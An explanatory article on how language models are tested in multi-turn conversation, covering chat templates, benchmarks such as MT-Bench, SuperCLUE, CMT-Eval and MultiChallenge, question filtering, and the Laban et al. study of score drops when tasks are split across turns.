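# Multi-turn dialogue evaluation of language models

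## What a conversation is to a language model, and what a test of one measures

Multi-turn dialogue evaluation tests language models in conversation, where a reply has to fit what came before it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their makers trained further on text formatted as messages. People mostly use these assistants by going back and forth, asking a question, reading the answer, then correcting it or adding a detail they forgot. Most tests have been simpler, with the tester sending one complete question and grading one answer.

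A language model can score much lower when a task is spread over several messages than when it comes in one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks both ways, and scores were 39% lower on average when the tasks were spread out. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that, among newer models, a high score on the one-message version does not guarantee a small drop.

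### What the model receives

A conversation that appears on screen as two parties taking turns reaches the model as one text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them, explains that every language model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. Software turns the list of messages into that sequence and adds markers that show who wrote each one. Three roles are common. The system message usually comes first and holds standing directions for the model, user messages come from the person, and assistant messages are the model's replies.

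Suppose the system message is "Answer in one sentence." Someone asks how much flour 12 pancakes need, then asks about milk, then changes the number of pancakes. When the time comes for the third reply, the model's input is this single run of text, with the markers described in words:

> *(system message opens)* Answer in one sentence. *(user message opens)* How much flour do I need for 12 pancakes? *(assistant message opens)* About 250 grams. *(user message opens)* And milk? *(assistant message opens)* About 500 millilitres. *(user message opens)* Make that 18 pancakes. *(assistant message opens)*

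The text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In this example, a correct reply would give 375 grams of flour and 750 millilitres of milk. Hugging Face warns that without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The question "And milk?" makes sense only with the earlier messages, which show that it is about pancakes. The amounts to scale up come from the model's own replies. If the first reply had wrongly said 350 grams, the third request would include that number with nothing to mark it as a mistake, and a model that multiplied correctly would get 525.

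Here, a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Li and colleagues write U₁ for the first user message and A₁ for the first reply, so a three-turn conversation is (U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, U₃, A₃). If S is the system message, the model generates the first reply from (S, U₁) and the third from (S, U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, U₃). The earlier messages and replies, from U₁ to A₂, are the conversation history.

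The model receives that history again at every turn. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes its service as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with each request. In the guide's example, the greeting "Hello, Claude" takes 12 input tokens. After a one-word reply and a second question, the input is 30 tokens, because the second request contains the first. OpenAI offers to store the conversation on its servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. The context window limits the total number of tokens that one request can use for input, output and reasoning.

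Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and whether that reasoning stays in the conversation history varies. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) tells developers to drop the reasoning from later requests once the model has given its final reply, except where the model was using tools. At the second turn, such a model's input includes its first answer but not the reasoning behind it. Some other models can keep the reasoning from earlier turns if the developer asks for it.

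Nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless a separate memory system adds it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a system that draws on past chats, saved notes and connected files but does not keep every detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar feature in Claude as a set of saved topics. Users can turn off either feature. A test that calls a model directly, without such a feature, starts each conversation with nothing from earlier ones.

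Because the history is only text, someone other than the model can write it, as Anthropic tells developers. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) fills in the earlier replies with output from an older model, GPT-4, so that every tested model continues the same conversation. This is a fixed history. The alternative is own history, where the tested model writes all the replies itself and continues from them. A fixed history makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out the mistakes that the tested model would have made in earlier turns.

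Those mistakes matter outside tests too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked to use a rival method, t-SNE. With its old reply in the history, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed that reply, the model wrote correct code.

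### Kinds of test and kinds of conversation

In a single-turn test, the model gets one message, such as "At what temperature does ethanol boil?", and the tester grades its reply. In a multi-turn test, the tester grades one or more replies that depend on a conversation of two or more turns. The pancake exchange becomes a multi-turn test if the tester grades the amounts in the third reply. The number of turns is often small. MT-Bench, an early and much-copied question set, has only two.

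Questions can also be closed-ended or open-ended. A closed-ended question, such as "Which planet is largest, Mars, Venus or Jupiter?", has a specific answer to check against, which may be a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a fact. An open-ended question, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why nobody could stand on Jupiter," calls for a fuller response, and many different responses could be good. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese-language question set, makes much the same distinction. Either type can come at any point in a conversation. A simple program can mark the planet question, but a person or a language model has to read the explanation for the ten-year-old.

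Conversations also differ in how their turns relate to each other. Laban and colleagues call a conversation episodic when its turns are related but a grader can treat each as a separate task. For example, a user asks for a 100-word notice saying that the library will close on Friday, then asks for the notice in Spanish, then for a version to fit on a door sign. The second and third requests refer back to the notice, but every request says what the user wants, so a grader can mark the three replies separately.

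An underspecified request lacks details that a correct answer needs, and later turns supply them. Laban and colleagues use an arithmetic problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the goal is 60. Eight melt per hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after five hours. The researchers split the problem into five messages, a procedure they call sharding. The first message contains only the question, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The next three mention a sister, the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, and the last adds the melting.

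After four messages, the obvious answer is three hours, which is wrong. If a model gives that answer, it is still in the conversation history when a later message mentions the melting, and the model must discard it rather than adjust it. This problem seldom arises in an episodic conversation, because each task is given all at once.

It can be hard to decide when a request has become answerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counts a conversation as underspecified until the user has revealed every detail on a list drawn up beforehand, and as answerable from then on. By that rule the snowball problem stays underspecified for four messages, and the sister makes no difference. But when eight people audited the 504 conversations generated for the test, they repeatedly found listed details that only confirmed what a reader would have assumed anyway. After repairs and deletions, 423 conversations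 remained. Whether information is missing depends partly on what is reasonable to assume, and a model should not lose marks for sensibly assuming the usual case.

Researchers disagree about which kind of conversation to study. Laban and colleagues argue that people naturally leave things out, so episodic tests overstate the models' ability. Huang and colleagues object that sharded problems imitate real use only narrowly, because they include no changes of subject and no follow-up questions that stand alone. They had a language model classify user messages from logged conversations, and it labelled 36.4% of them as largely self-contained. Both points seem right, so a score from one kind of conversation is weak evidence about the other.

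### What question sets test, and how graders mark it

Question sets commonly test four things. Comprehension is understanding a text or earlier turns, such as identifying which clause of a pasted lease covers repairs. Generation is producing something new, such as a story or a working program. Professional knowledge is what a doctor, lawyer or accountant would know. Safety covers requests and situations where a bad reply could hurt someone, which can call for careful help as often as for a refusal.

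All four depend on instruction following, because each task reaches the model as an instruction and the grader sees only the reply. A 400-word summary fails a user who asked for 50 words, even if it shows perfect comprehension. Conversation gives the model more instructions to track. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) describes users who clarify a vague request, widen it, revise it, add new conditions, or expect a tone set at the start to last to the end. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025) separates instruction following from "conversational engagement", which covers exchanges like a health consultation where the person's aim emerges along the way. The separation is useful for sorting tests, but the categories overlap, since a patient who writes "no jargon, please" has also given an instruction.

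A common grading tool is the LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies by scoring each one or picking the better of two. Testers use it because reading thousands of open-ended replies by hand is slow and expensive, though how far to trust its grades is a separate question.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often yes-or-no questions, that a person or an LLM judge uses to grade a reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 weighted criteria, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns.

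### Why a lower score is hard to interpret

When a model scores lower in conversation, the cause could be the extra turns, harder questions, missing information or the scoring method. These causes are hard to separate in DistressBench, where Rein and colleagues report scores across 25 models of 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single-turn ones.

The extra turns may explain the lower multi-turn scores, since the test keeps the model's own replies in the conversation history. Nearly all the multi-turn conversations have three turns, so the model usually has two of its earlier replies in its input when it writes the graded one. But the 299 single-turn tasks and the 419 multi-turn tasks use different scenarios and rubrics, and the multi-turn tasks may simply be harder. One person may also spread over three messages what another would put in one, so the model's first replies are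 based on incomplete information.

The judges see the whole conversation but give credit only for the last reply, so a model that names a crisis line at the start and does not repeat it can lose the point. Rein and colleagues looked at conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but missed at least one step toward help that the rubric required. In 18% of these, the last reply offered no route to human help, but only 5.5% offered none anywhere in the conversation. They defend grading the last reply by arguing that help given only earlier does not serve the user, which is debatable when the earlier message is still on the screen. Clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable to settle the cause of this gap, and the researchers report it without explaining it.

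A matched comparison gives a model the same task in single-turn and multi-turn form, which rules out some possible causes of a poor multi-turn score. Graf and colleagues put a self-contained question at the end of a conversation on related topics, then have an LLM judge compare the model's reply with its reply to the question alone. Because the question is self-contained, missing information can't explain a difference between the replies. If the extra turns did no harm, the reply given in conversation should win about half the time. It won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for the small open model Qwen 3 8B, so the extra turns seem to hurt some models and not others.

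The snowball problem is also matched, but it combines extra turns with missing information, so either could cause a drop in the score. Even the cleaner design leaves some doubt about scoring, because a late reply may reasonably skip what an earlier one covered, and a judge that compares it with a stand-alone answer could count the omission as a fault.

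## How single-turn and multi-turn question sets are written

The meaning of a multi-turn score depends on how the questions were written. The makers of a question set usually choose the abilities to test, collect or write a first question for each, add follow-ups and check the result. Many then discard questions that are easy for models. All of these choices affect the scores, and discarding easy questions can affect them greatly.

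### MT-Bench

The usual tests of the early 2020s barely distinguished chat models from the base models they were built on, which had been trained to continue text but not to converse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which they had made by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations. LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Both correctly answered that the money supply grows when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked in a follow-up for three examples of how this affects daily life, Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs, but LLaMA gave three versions of "increasing the money supply".

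MT-Bench was designed to detect this kind of difference. It has 80 handwritten two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories common among users' requests: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, scientific knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. In one question, the user first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then in the second turn tells the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

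Conversation history can make a question easier as well as harder. In one maths question, the first part is to find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the second is to find the x that makes f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a model that got the first part right already has the answer to the second, x = 2. Without the first part, the model would have to solve a cubic equation.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10, and a model's result is the average over all 160 turns. Half of those are first turns with no earlier dialogue, so a model can do well overall while being weaker on follow-ups. Human graders preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on the second turn than on the first, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that multi-turn questions better separate the more advanced models.

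GPT-4 already scored close to the maximum in the original MT-Bench tests, with 8.99 against 7.94 for GPT-3.5, 6.39 for Vicuna-13B and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B. In January 2025, *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) described MT-Bench as saturated, meaning that leading models all scored close to the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains why a saturated test is useless for comparing those models. A question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, because nearly all of them pass a much easier question and fail a much harder one. MT-Bench is also only in English, and *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists the risk that models have memorised its small set of questions.

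### SuperCLUE

SuperCLUE, the Chinese question set from 2023, bases the abilities it tests on users' queries. Xu and colleagues collected 9,900 votes through a website where visitors typed a query, read replies from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. Most of the queries fell into ten groups: understanding and extracting meaning, small talk, conversation that depends on context, creative writing, encyclopaedic knowledge, code, logic, calculation, role-play and safety. The team labelled 30 queries per group by hand, trained a small classifier on those 300 to sort the rest, and had four people correct its output.

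They then chose 30 single-turn open-ended questions for each ability and wrote a follow-up to each by hand, which gave 300 single-turn and 300 multi-turn questions. In one pair quoted in *CMT-Eval* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2025), the first message asks for a description of sunrise over Huangshan, a mountain in eastern China, and the follow-up asks the model to revise its answer so that every sentence relates to the red sun.

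Each single-turn question also has a four-choice version with the same stem, the part that poses the problem. GPT-3.5 drafted the options, and reviewers checked in three rounds that exactly one was correct. The team gave GPT-3.5 an example to imitate, adapted from an open-ended task. In the open-ended task, a friend wants to copy exaggerated weight-loss methods she has seen online, and the model has to think of ways to stop her. The four-choice version asks what one should do and lists possible answers, which is much easier because the model only has to recognise sensible advice rather than come up with it.

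To score the open-ended questions, GPT-4 compared each reply with ChatGPT's reply to the same question and picked the better one or declared a tie. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons that it won or tied. For the follow-ups, the judge could see the first exchange but mainly graded the second reply. These are the results for the 11 models, all from 2023:

| Model | Four-choice (% correct) | Single-turn (% won or tied) | Multi-turn (% won or tied) |
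|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| Claude Instant | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| SparkDesk | 55.7 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 56.7 | 57.1 | 41.7 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 |
| 360 Brain | 56.4 | 28.9 | 18.4 |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 15.2 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 |

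The eight models from MiniMax to MOSS are Chinese. Seven of them scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on the four-choice version, so their order there means little. The same seven ranged from 28.9% to 65.3% on the single-turn open-ended questions. SparkDesk came seventh of the eight on the four-choice version and second on the open-ended one. The multiple-choice results alone were almost no help in judging which of these models wrote better answers.

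On the follow-ups, GPT-4 and Claude Instant scored almost the same as before, while every Chinese model dropped by 10 to 27 points. The test's design makes these drops weak evidence that conversation itself lowers weaker models' scores.

The follow-up is a different question from the first, which complicates comparing their scores. Rewriting a description so that every sentence mentions the sun may be harder than writing the description, and it might be just as hard if someone pasted the description into a single message. The size of the drop also varied by ability. MiniMax fell from 53% to 14% in code generation but only from 34% to 30% in calculation. It may have had more trouble with conversations about code, or the writers may have made the code follow-ups harder. With 30 questions per ability, each question is worth more than three percentage points, so chance matters too.

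Every score is also relative to ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT was especially good at follow-ups, other models would score lower on them even if their own replies were no worse. If GPT-4 and ChatGPT both got worse by the same amount, GPT-4's score would hardly move. Its scores of 94.5% and 94.9% show that it kept its lead over ChatGPT, but they don't show whether its replies stayed as good.

Counting ties as successes also makes a model's score depend on how often it ties. Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons with ChatGPT, ties 40 and loses 30, for a score of 70%. If harder follow-ups make ties rarer, it might win 45, tie 10 and lose 45. Its score would fall to 55%, though it still wins as often as it loses.

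Xu and colleagues also checked which part of SuperCLUE best matched the votes on their website. They used correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 being a perfect match. The correlation was 0.80 for the four-choice questions, 0.87 for the single-turn questions and 0.90 for the multi-turn ones. A roughly equal mix of four-choice and multi-turn scores reached 0.94. They concluded that these two formats complement each other. That may be true, but the calculation covers only five models, and they fitted the mix to those same five. With so few models, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is far too small to show that adding follow-up questions predicts users' preferences better.

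### Dialogue as a category or as a condition

MT-Bench and SuperCLUE ask follow-up questions for every ability they test, including coding and role-play. A test can instead treat multi-turn dialogue as one ability among many, as *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024) does in evaluating 14 models for HKU Business School in Hong Kong. In English, the same researchers' *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Li and Miao) lists three core areas: natural language proficiency, disciplinary expertise, and safety and responsibility. Multi-turn dialogue is one of nine tasks in the language area, which also includes translation and summarising. It tests whether a model remembers the first exchange and stays coherent over two replies.

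The HKU team collected most of its dialogue questions through online questionnaires from people who had used language models. The team corrected typing errors but otherwise kept the wording, arguing that test questions should not be worded to suit the models.

Disciplinary expertise was tested with more than 1,250 multiple-choice questions in school and university subjects, such as chemistry, history and medicine. Many of the school questions came from entrance exams set in 2023. Many of the university questions came from exams at four universities, most of which had never published those exams. Both choices make it less likely that the questions were in a model's training data.

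This design shows that models with equal dialogue scores can differ widely in subject knowledge. The model from the Chinese company 360 scored 98.93 out of 100 on dialogue, tied with Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 for the best result, but answered 52.78% of the subject questions correctly, against 73.07% for Ernie Bot. Seven of the 14 models scored 92 or more on dialogue, so the task was already too easy to rank the leaders.

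Dialogue also makes up only about 4.5% of the overall score, because it is one of nine equally weighted tasks in the language area, which accounts for 40.56% of the total. A Chinese version of Llama 2 scored only 30.71 on dialogue and finished twelfth overall. A dialogue score of 98.93 would have raised its total by about three points and left it in twelfth place. The dialogue column is therefore a better guide to conversational ability than the overall ranking.

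Separate categories help users see which model is good at what, and closed questions are easy to grade. HKU Business School (2025) later devoted a whole evaluation to advanced reasoning. But because each chemistry question is asked on its own, the results can't show whether a model that answers it correctly would still do so five messages into a conversation. To test this, evaluators have to write follow-up questions for chemistry too and decide how to grade the replies.

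### Speech acts and personas

Users have little room to change their minds in a two-turn conversation. Tian and colleagues criticize many multi-turn sets for giving a whole conversation a single task, such as refining a summary, whereas real users switch tasks. Their CMT-Eval contains 596 Chinese conversations with 4,431 turns in total, or about seven per conversation.

They plan these conversations using speech acts, a linguistics term for what someone does by saying something, such as requesting or correcting. They settled on six after studying logs of real chats. A user can make a suggestion ("Please rephrase this in simpler terms"), give feedback ("I find that hard to understand"), add information ("I forgot to mention that I live in Canada"), modify information ("I meant to say April instead of March"), ask a follow-up question, or change the topic.

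To build a conversation, the team takes a first question from chats with ChatGLM, from earlier user studies, or from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They match it to one of eight personas, invented users with a name, an occupation, interests and a way of writing. A template sets the number of turns and the speech acts that must occur. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, then writes the rest of the user's messages, along with provisional replies to keep the conversation going. Finally, the team adds typing errors, such as a wrong character that looks or sounds like the right one, with extra errors for a persona called Mr Qi.

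People review the results and check, among other things, that the user's messages do not depend on the provisional replies. This matters because every tested model gets the same user messages but responds based on its own earlier replies. For example, a model that had given only two examples could not follow the request "Make your third example shorter."

In one conversation, the persona Ms Zhang asks for a fable of at most 800 characters that continues Maupassant's story "The Necklace". She says she teaches high school literature and wants the fable to teach honesty. She then decides that honesty is too narrow and proposes effort and hope. Next she praises the moral but asks for livelier writing, and finally she asks for a story about being content with what one has. By the last turn, a model has to drop the honesty theme but keep to the 800-character limit. The SuperCLUE follow-up about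 the red sun doesn't require a model to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

The standard set has 271 conversations, just under half of the total. Another 262 are harder, with additions such as a length limit that applies to every reply, a vague request that should prompt a clarifying question, or a final message asking the model to combine everything discussed so far. The remaining 63 open with a text of 2,500 to 3,000 words.

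On the standard set, the six models tested, all released in 2024, scored lowest when the user changed the topic. On a scale of 1 to 5, they averaged 3.99 when the user moved to a new topic and 4.43 when the user returned to the original one. They scored highest on suggestions, where the user says what to change.

All six also scored lowest with Mr Qi. Tian and colleagues attribute this to his dialect and grammatical errors. That is plausible, but he also asks about different topics from the other personas, and the researchers found that topics affect the scores. Rewriting the same conversations in another persona's style would separate the two explanations.

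### Keeping the questions that models fail

CMT-Eval deliberately adds difficulty to its questions but doesn't require any particular model to fail them. Makers of other sets test draft questions on models and keep the ones the models struggle with. When leading models answer nearly every question in a set correctly, this filtering is an efficient way to find questions that still distinguish between them.

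For MultiChallenge, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used language models to draft test conversations and people to edit them. One model planned a conversation intended to bring about a particular kind of mistake, a second wrote the user's messages, and a third replied. They drew the replying model at random for each conversation from a pool of six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that no single model's weaknesses would dominate. They discarded any conversation in which the replying model made no mistake within the turn limit. Human editors made sure that the remaining conversations were natural and the failures fair, and the conversations then went through two layers of review by other people. Editing a draft took 73.6 minutes on average, compared with 154.4 minutes for writing a test conversation from scratch.

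A conversation stayed in the set only if at least three of the six models failed it, and the final set had 273 conversations. Since at most three models could pass any conversation, the average score of the six could not exceed 50% on the replies used for filtering, though an individual model could score higher and new replies might score differently. The rule partly explains the scores below 50% that the paper presents as a sign of how hard the test is (the best of the six got 41.4%).

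Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built *SC-Safety*, another Chinese set, because most models scored above 95% on earlier Chinese safety tests. They took a question and a follow-up from an existing collection, put them to a model and graded the replies for safety. If a reply was unsafe, they added the question to the set. Otherwise they rewrote the question and tried again, until they got an unsafe reply or gave up on it. The finished set has 4,912 open-ended questions. Because this process looks for wording that draws unsafe replies, the share of unsafe replies on the set is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would get one.

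Filtering a question set to keep only the questions that a model fails lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. Suppose two models each fail 20 of 100 questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 20 questions that one model failed, that model scores 0% and the other scores about 80%, although both scored 80% on the full set. Real models' mistakes overlap, so the difference should be smaller.

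Filtering questions against one model can leave many clues that another model can use. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines legal multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from the options alone, which is a flaw in the questions. The researchers hid the question text and filtered the items until Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, picked the right option for 51.5% of the same items without seeing the questions.

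*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) likewise reports, from earlier experiments with 18 models, that filtering questions against one model most lowered the scores of models built on it, and that the ranking changed with the choice of filter model. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A model may fail such a question because the expected answer is debatable, which is a good reason for MultiChallenge's check that failures are fair. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to score models on items chosen using those models' outputs.

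Sirdeshmukh and colleagues admit that MultiChallenge is biased against its six filter models, but argue that comparisons among models released later are fair. This seems right for models unrelated to the six, but is less certain for successors of the six, which may have inherited some of the same weaknesses. The best model on Scale AI's leaderboard page, *MultiChallenge*, had reached 75.5% by 2026. Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, changed the LLM judge in February 2026 and revised the grading questions for 54 tasks, so older published scores may not be comparable with new ones.

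*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) screened whole question sets for difficulty, rather than individual questions. It drew 30 questions at random from each of 11 single-turn sets and put every question to three models ten times each. It accepted a set only if, for at least 35% of the sampled questions, at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Three widely used sets, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, reached only 7% to 27%. From the accepted sets, it took either every question or a random sample, so no individual question was kept or dropped because a particular model failed it. The test therefore still contains many questions that every model passes or every model fails.

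Filtering can also produce a gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores even when conversation has no effect. According to Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, leading models scored below 50% on MultiChallenge but were near-perfect on earlier multi-turn sets such as MT-Bench. Conversation alone can't explain that difference, because both sets are multi-turn. A team that keeps only the multi-turn questions that models fail, and compares the results with an unfiltered single-turn set, will see a similar drop and may attribute it to conversation. To avoid this, the team has to filter both sets the same way or use a matched comparison.

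## Giving the same task in one message and in several

A model may score lower on a multi-turn test set than on a single-turn one because the questions are harder or the grading is stricter. Evaluators can attribute the lower score to the multi-turn format only if they give the model the same tasks in both forms and grade them the same way.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, define what has to stay the same. Let q be the complete instruction and u₁ to u_N the user's messages in the conversation, and let I stand for the information in a message that matters for the task. The two forms match if

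I(q) = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … ∪ I(u_N),

which means that the messages together contain the same information as the instruction. In an underspecified conversation, each message must also contain less than the whole. Any difference in score then comes from how the information reaches the model. That still covers several changes. The wording is different, there are more turns, some details arrive late, and the model's own earlier replies become part of its input. A test needs extra conditions to tell these apart.

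### How sharding works

Laban and colleagues published the best-known comparison of this kind in May 2025. The paper won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, according to the project's web page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

The researchers took complete instructions from existing single-turn datasets and split each one into pieces called shards. GPT-4o marked the separate pieces of information in each instruction, and the researchers discarded any instruction with fewer than three. GPT-4o then rewrote the pieces as things a person might type. The first shard always gives the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. In the snowball problem, the question of how long Jay will need comes last in the original and first in the sharded version.

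To check that no information was missing, the researchers joined the shards into one bulleted message and ran it ten times, then did the same with the bullets shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both lists scored at least 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers reviewed every instruction in the final set.

These rules favour detailed requests. Only 45 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, yielded good shards, because most of the rest were too simple to split. The results are therefore a poor guide to how models perform on simple questions.

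The finished collection has about 600 instructions for six tasks. Models write Python functions, database queries and API calls (commands to other software, such as one that plays songs on a music service). They also solve school maths problems, write captions for tables, and summarise about 20 documents with citations. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms:

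- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** a conversation that reveals at most one shard per turn.

The concatenated form uses the same wording as the sharded form but puts it in a single message, like the full form. If a model does well on the full and concatenated forms but badly on the sharded one, the rewording can't be the reason.

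### The snowball problem in conversation

In the full and concatenated forms, the prompt includes the melting rate from the start, so the model can work out the correct answer, 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

In the sharded form, a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) begins by asking how long Jay will need. If the tested model replies by asking how fast Jay works, the simulator gives the rate next, because it picks whichever shard best fits the conversation. Once the tested model has also been given the target, it can calculate 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Another language model classifies this as an answer attempt and extracts the 3, which the grading program marks as wrong. The tested model isn't shown the mark, and the simulator goes on to the next shard.

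When the user later mentions that snowballs melt, a model that adjusts its old answer might calculate that 24 melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is also wrong, because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the simulator runs out of shards. Laban and colleagues point out that this favours the sharded form, because the model may attempt an answer at every turn and gets credit for its best attempt, while in the other two forms it has only one. A model could also pass by remembering the answer from its training data or by guessing correctly before it had all the facts. Lower scores in the sharded form are therefore more striking than they first appear. Mistakes by the simulator explain little of the loss, since they hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of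 the conversations the researchers checked.

### How much the scores fell

These are the average scores out of 100 for each task, calculated from each model's published results. The documents for the summary task were too long for two models' context windows, so that row covers 13 models.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
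| API calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The first four tasks are pass-or-fail. Captions get a score for how closely their wording matches captions written by people, and an LLM judge grades the summaries for coverage and citations. Scores on these two tasks are low even in the full form.

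The sharded score was lower than the full score in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A on captions, where the score rose from 27.7 to 27.9.

In their introduction, Laban and colleagues report an overall fall from about 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%. They calculated their headline figure of 39% by dividing the sharded score by the full score for each model and task, then averaging these ratios, which gave 61%. This method gives every task equal weight, however low its scores, so Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries counts as a drop of 86%. On the four pass-or-fail tasks alone, the average score fell from 84% to 49%, a relative drop of about 41%. The loss is large by any of these calculations, but the published scores do not closely match a fall from 90% to 65%.

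Stronger models lost nearly as much of their performance as weaker ones when a task was split across several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its single-message score on average, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two models that reason before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%. Input length is unlikely to have caused the drop, because every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens and most took fewer than 8,000.

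In the concatenated form, models kept 95.1% of their full performance on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that rewording the instructions did little harm. That conclusion is mostly right, but they had already removed instructions that scored badly as a list, so the figure was bound to be fairly high. The effect also varies by task. On Python functions, scores fall by an average of 21.5 points from the full to the sharded form, and 6.5 of those points are lost in the concatenated form. The fairest measure of the effect of spreading a task over several messages is the gap between the concatenated and sharded scores, which is 15 points for Python functions and 45 for database queries.

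### Two turns and a translation task

Splitting a request into five or more tiny messages might seem unfair, so Laban and colleagues tested whether the number of messages matters. They took 31 instructions, each split into eight shards, and had GPT-4o merge these into versions with two to seven shards. They then ran every version on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Splitting an instruction into two shards was enough to lower scores. GPT-4o's average score in a bad run (at the 10th percentile) was 81 with everything in one message, 38 with two shards and 19 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 58 to 23 with two shards and stayed between 10 and 16 with more. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of shards makes little difference once there are two or more, but GPT-4o's results suggest that more shards can make bad runs worse. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions were unusually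 complicated, since most in the main experiment had only three to five shards. Splitting a simpler request in two might lower scores less.

A translation task showed no loss. The researchers took 30 German documents of ten sentences each and asked the same two models to translate them into English. In the sharded form, each turn added two sentences and the model translated everything so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 in the full form and 40.9 in the sharded form, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1.

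This suggests that splitting a task over several turns isn't harmful in itself. A new German sentence seldom changes the correct translation of the earlier ones, so the model can keep its old work and add to it, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The evidence covers only two models, though, and the score measures overlap with a reference translation, so it could miss problems such as a name translated in two different ways.

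### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time. With ten runs of every instruction, Laban and colleagues could measure this variation. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one instruction, they calculate:

- **Average performance:** P̄ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) ÷ N
- **Aptitude:** A = the 90th percentile of the scores
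- **Unreliability:** U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

They then average each measure over all the instructions. Aptitude is meant to show how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability how much worse it does on a bad one.

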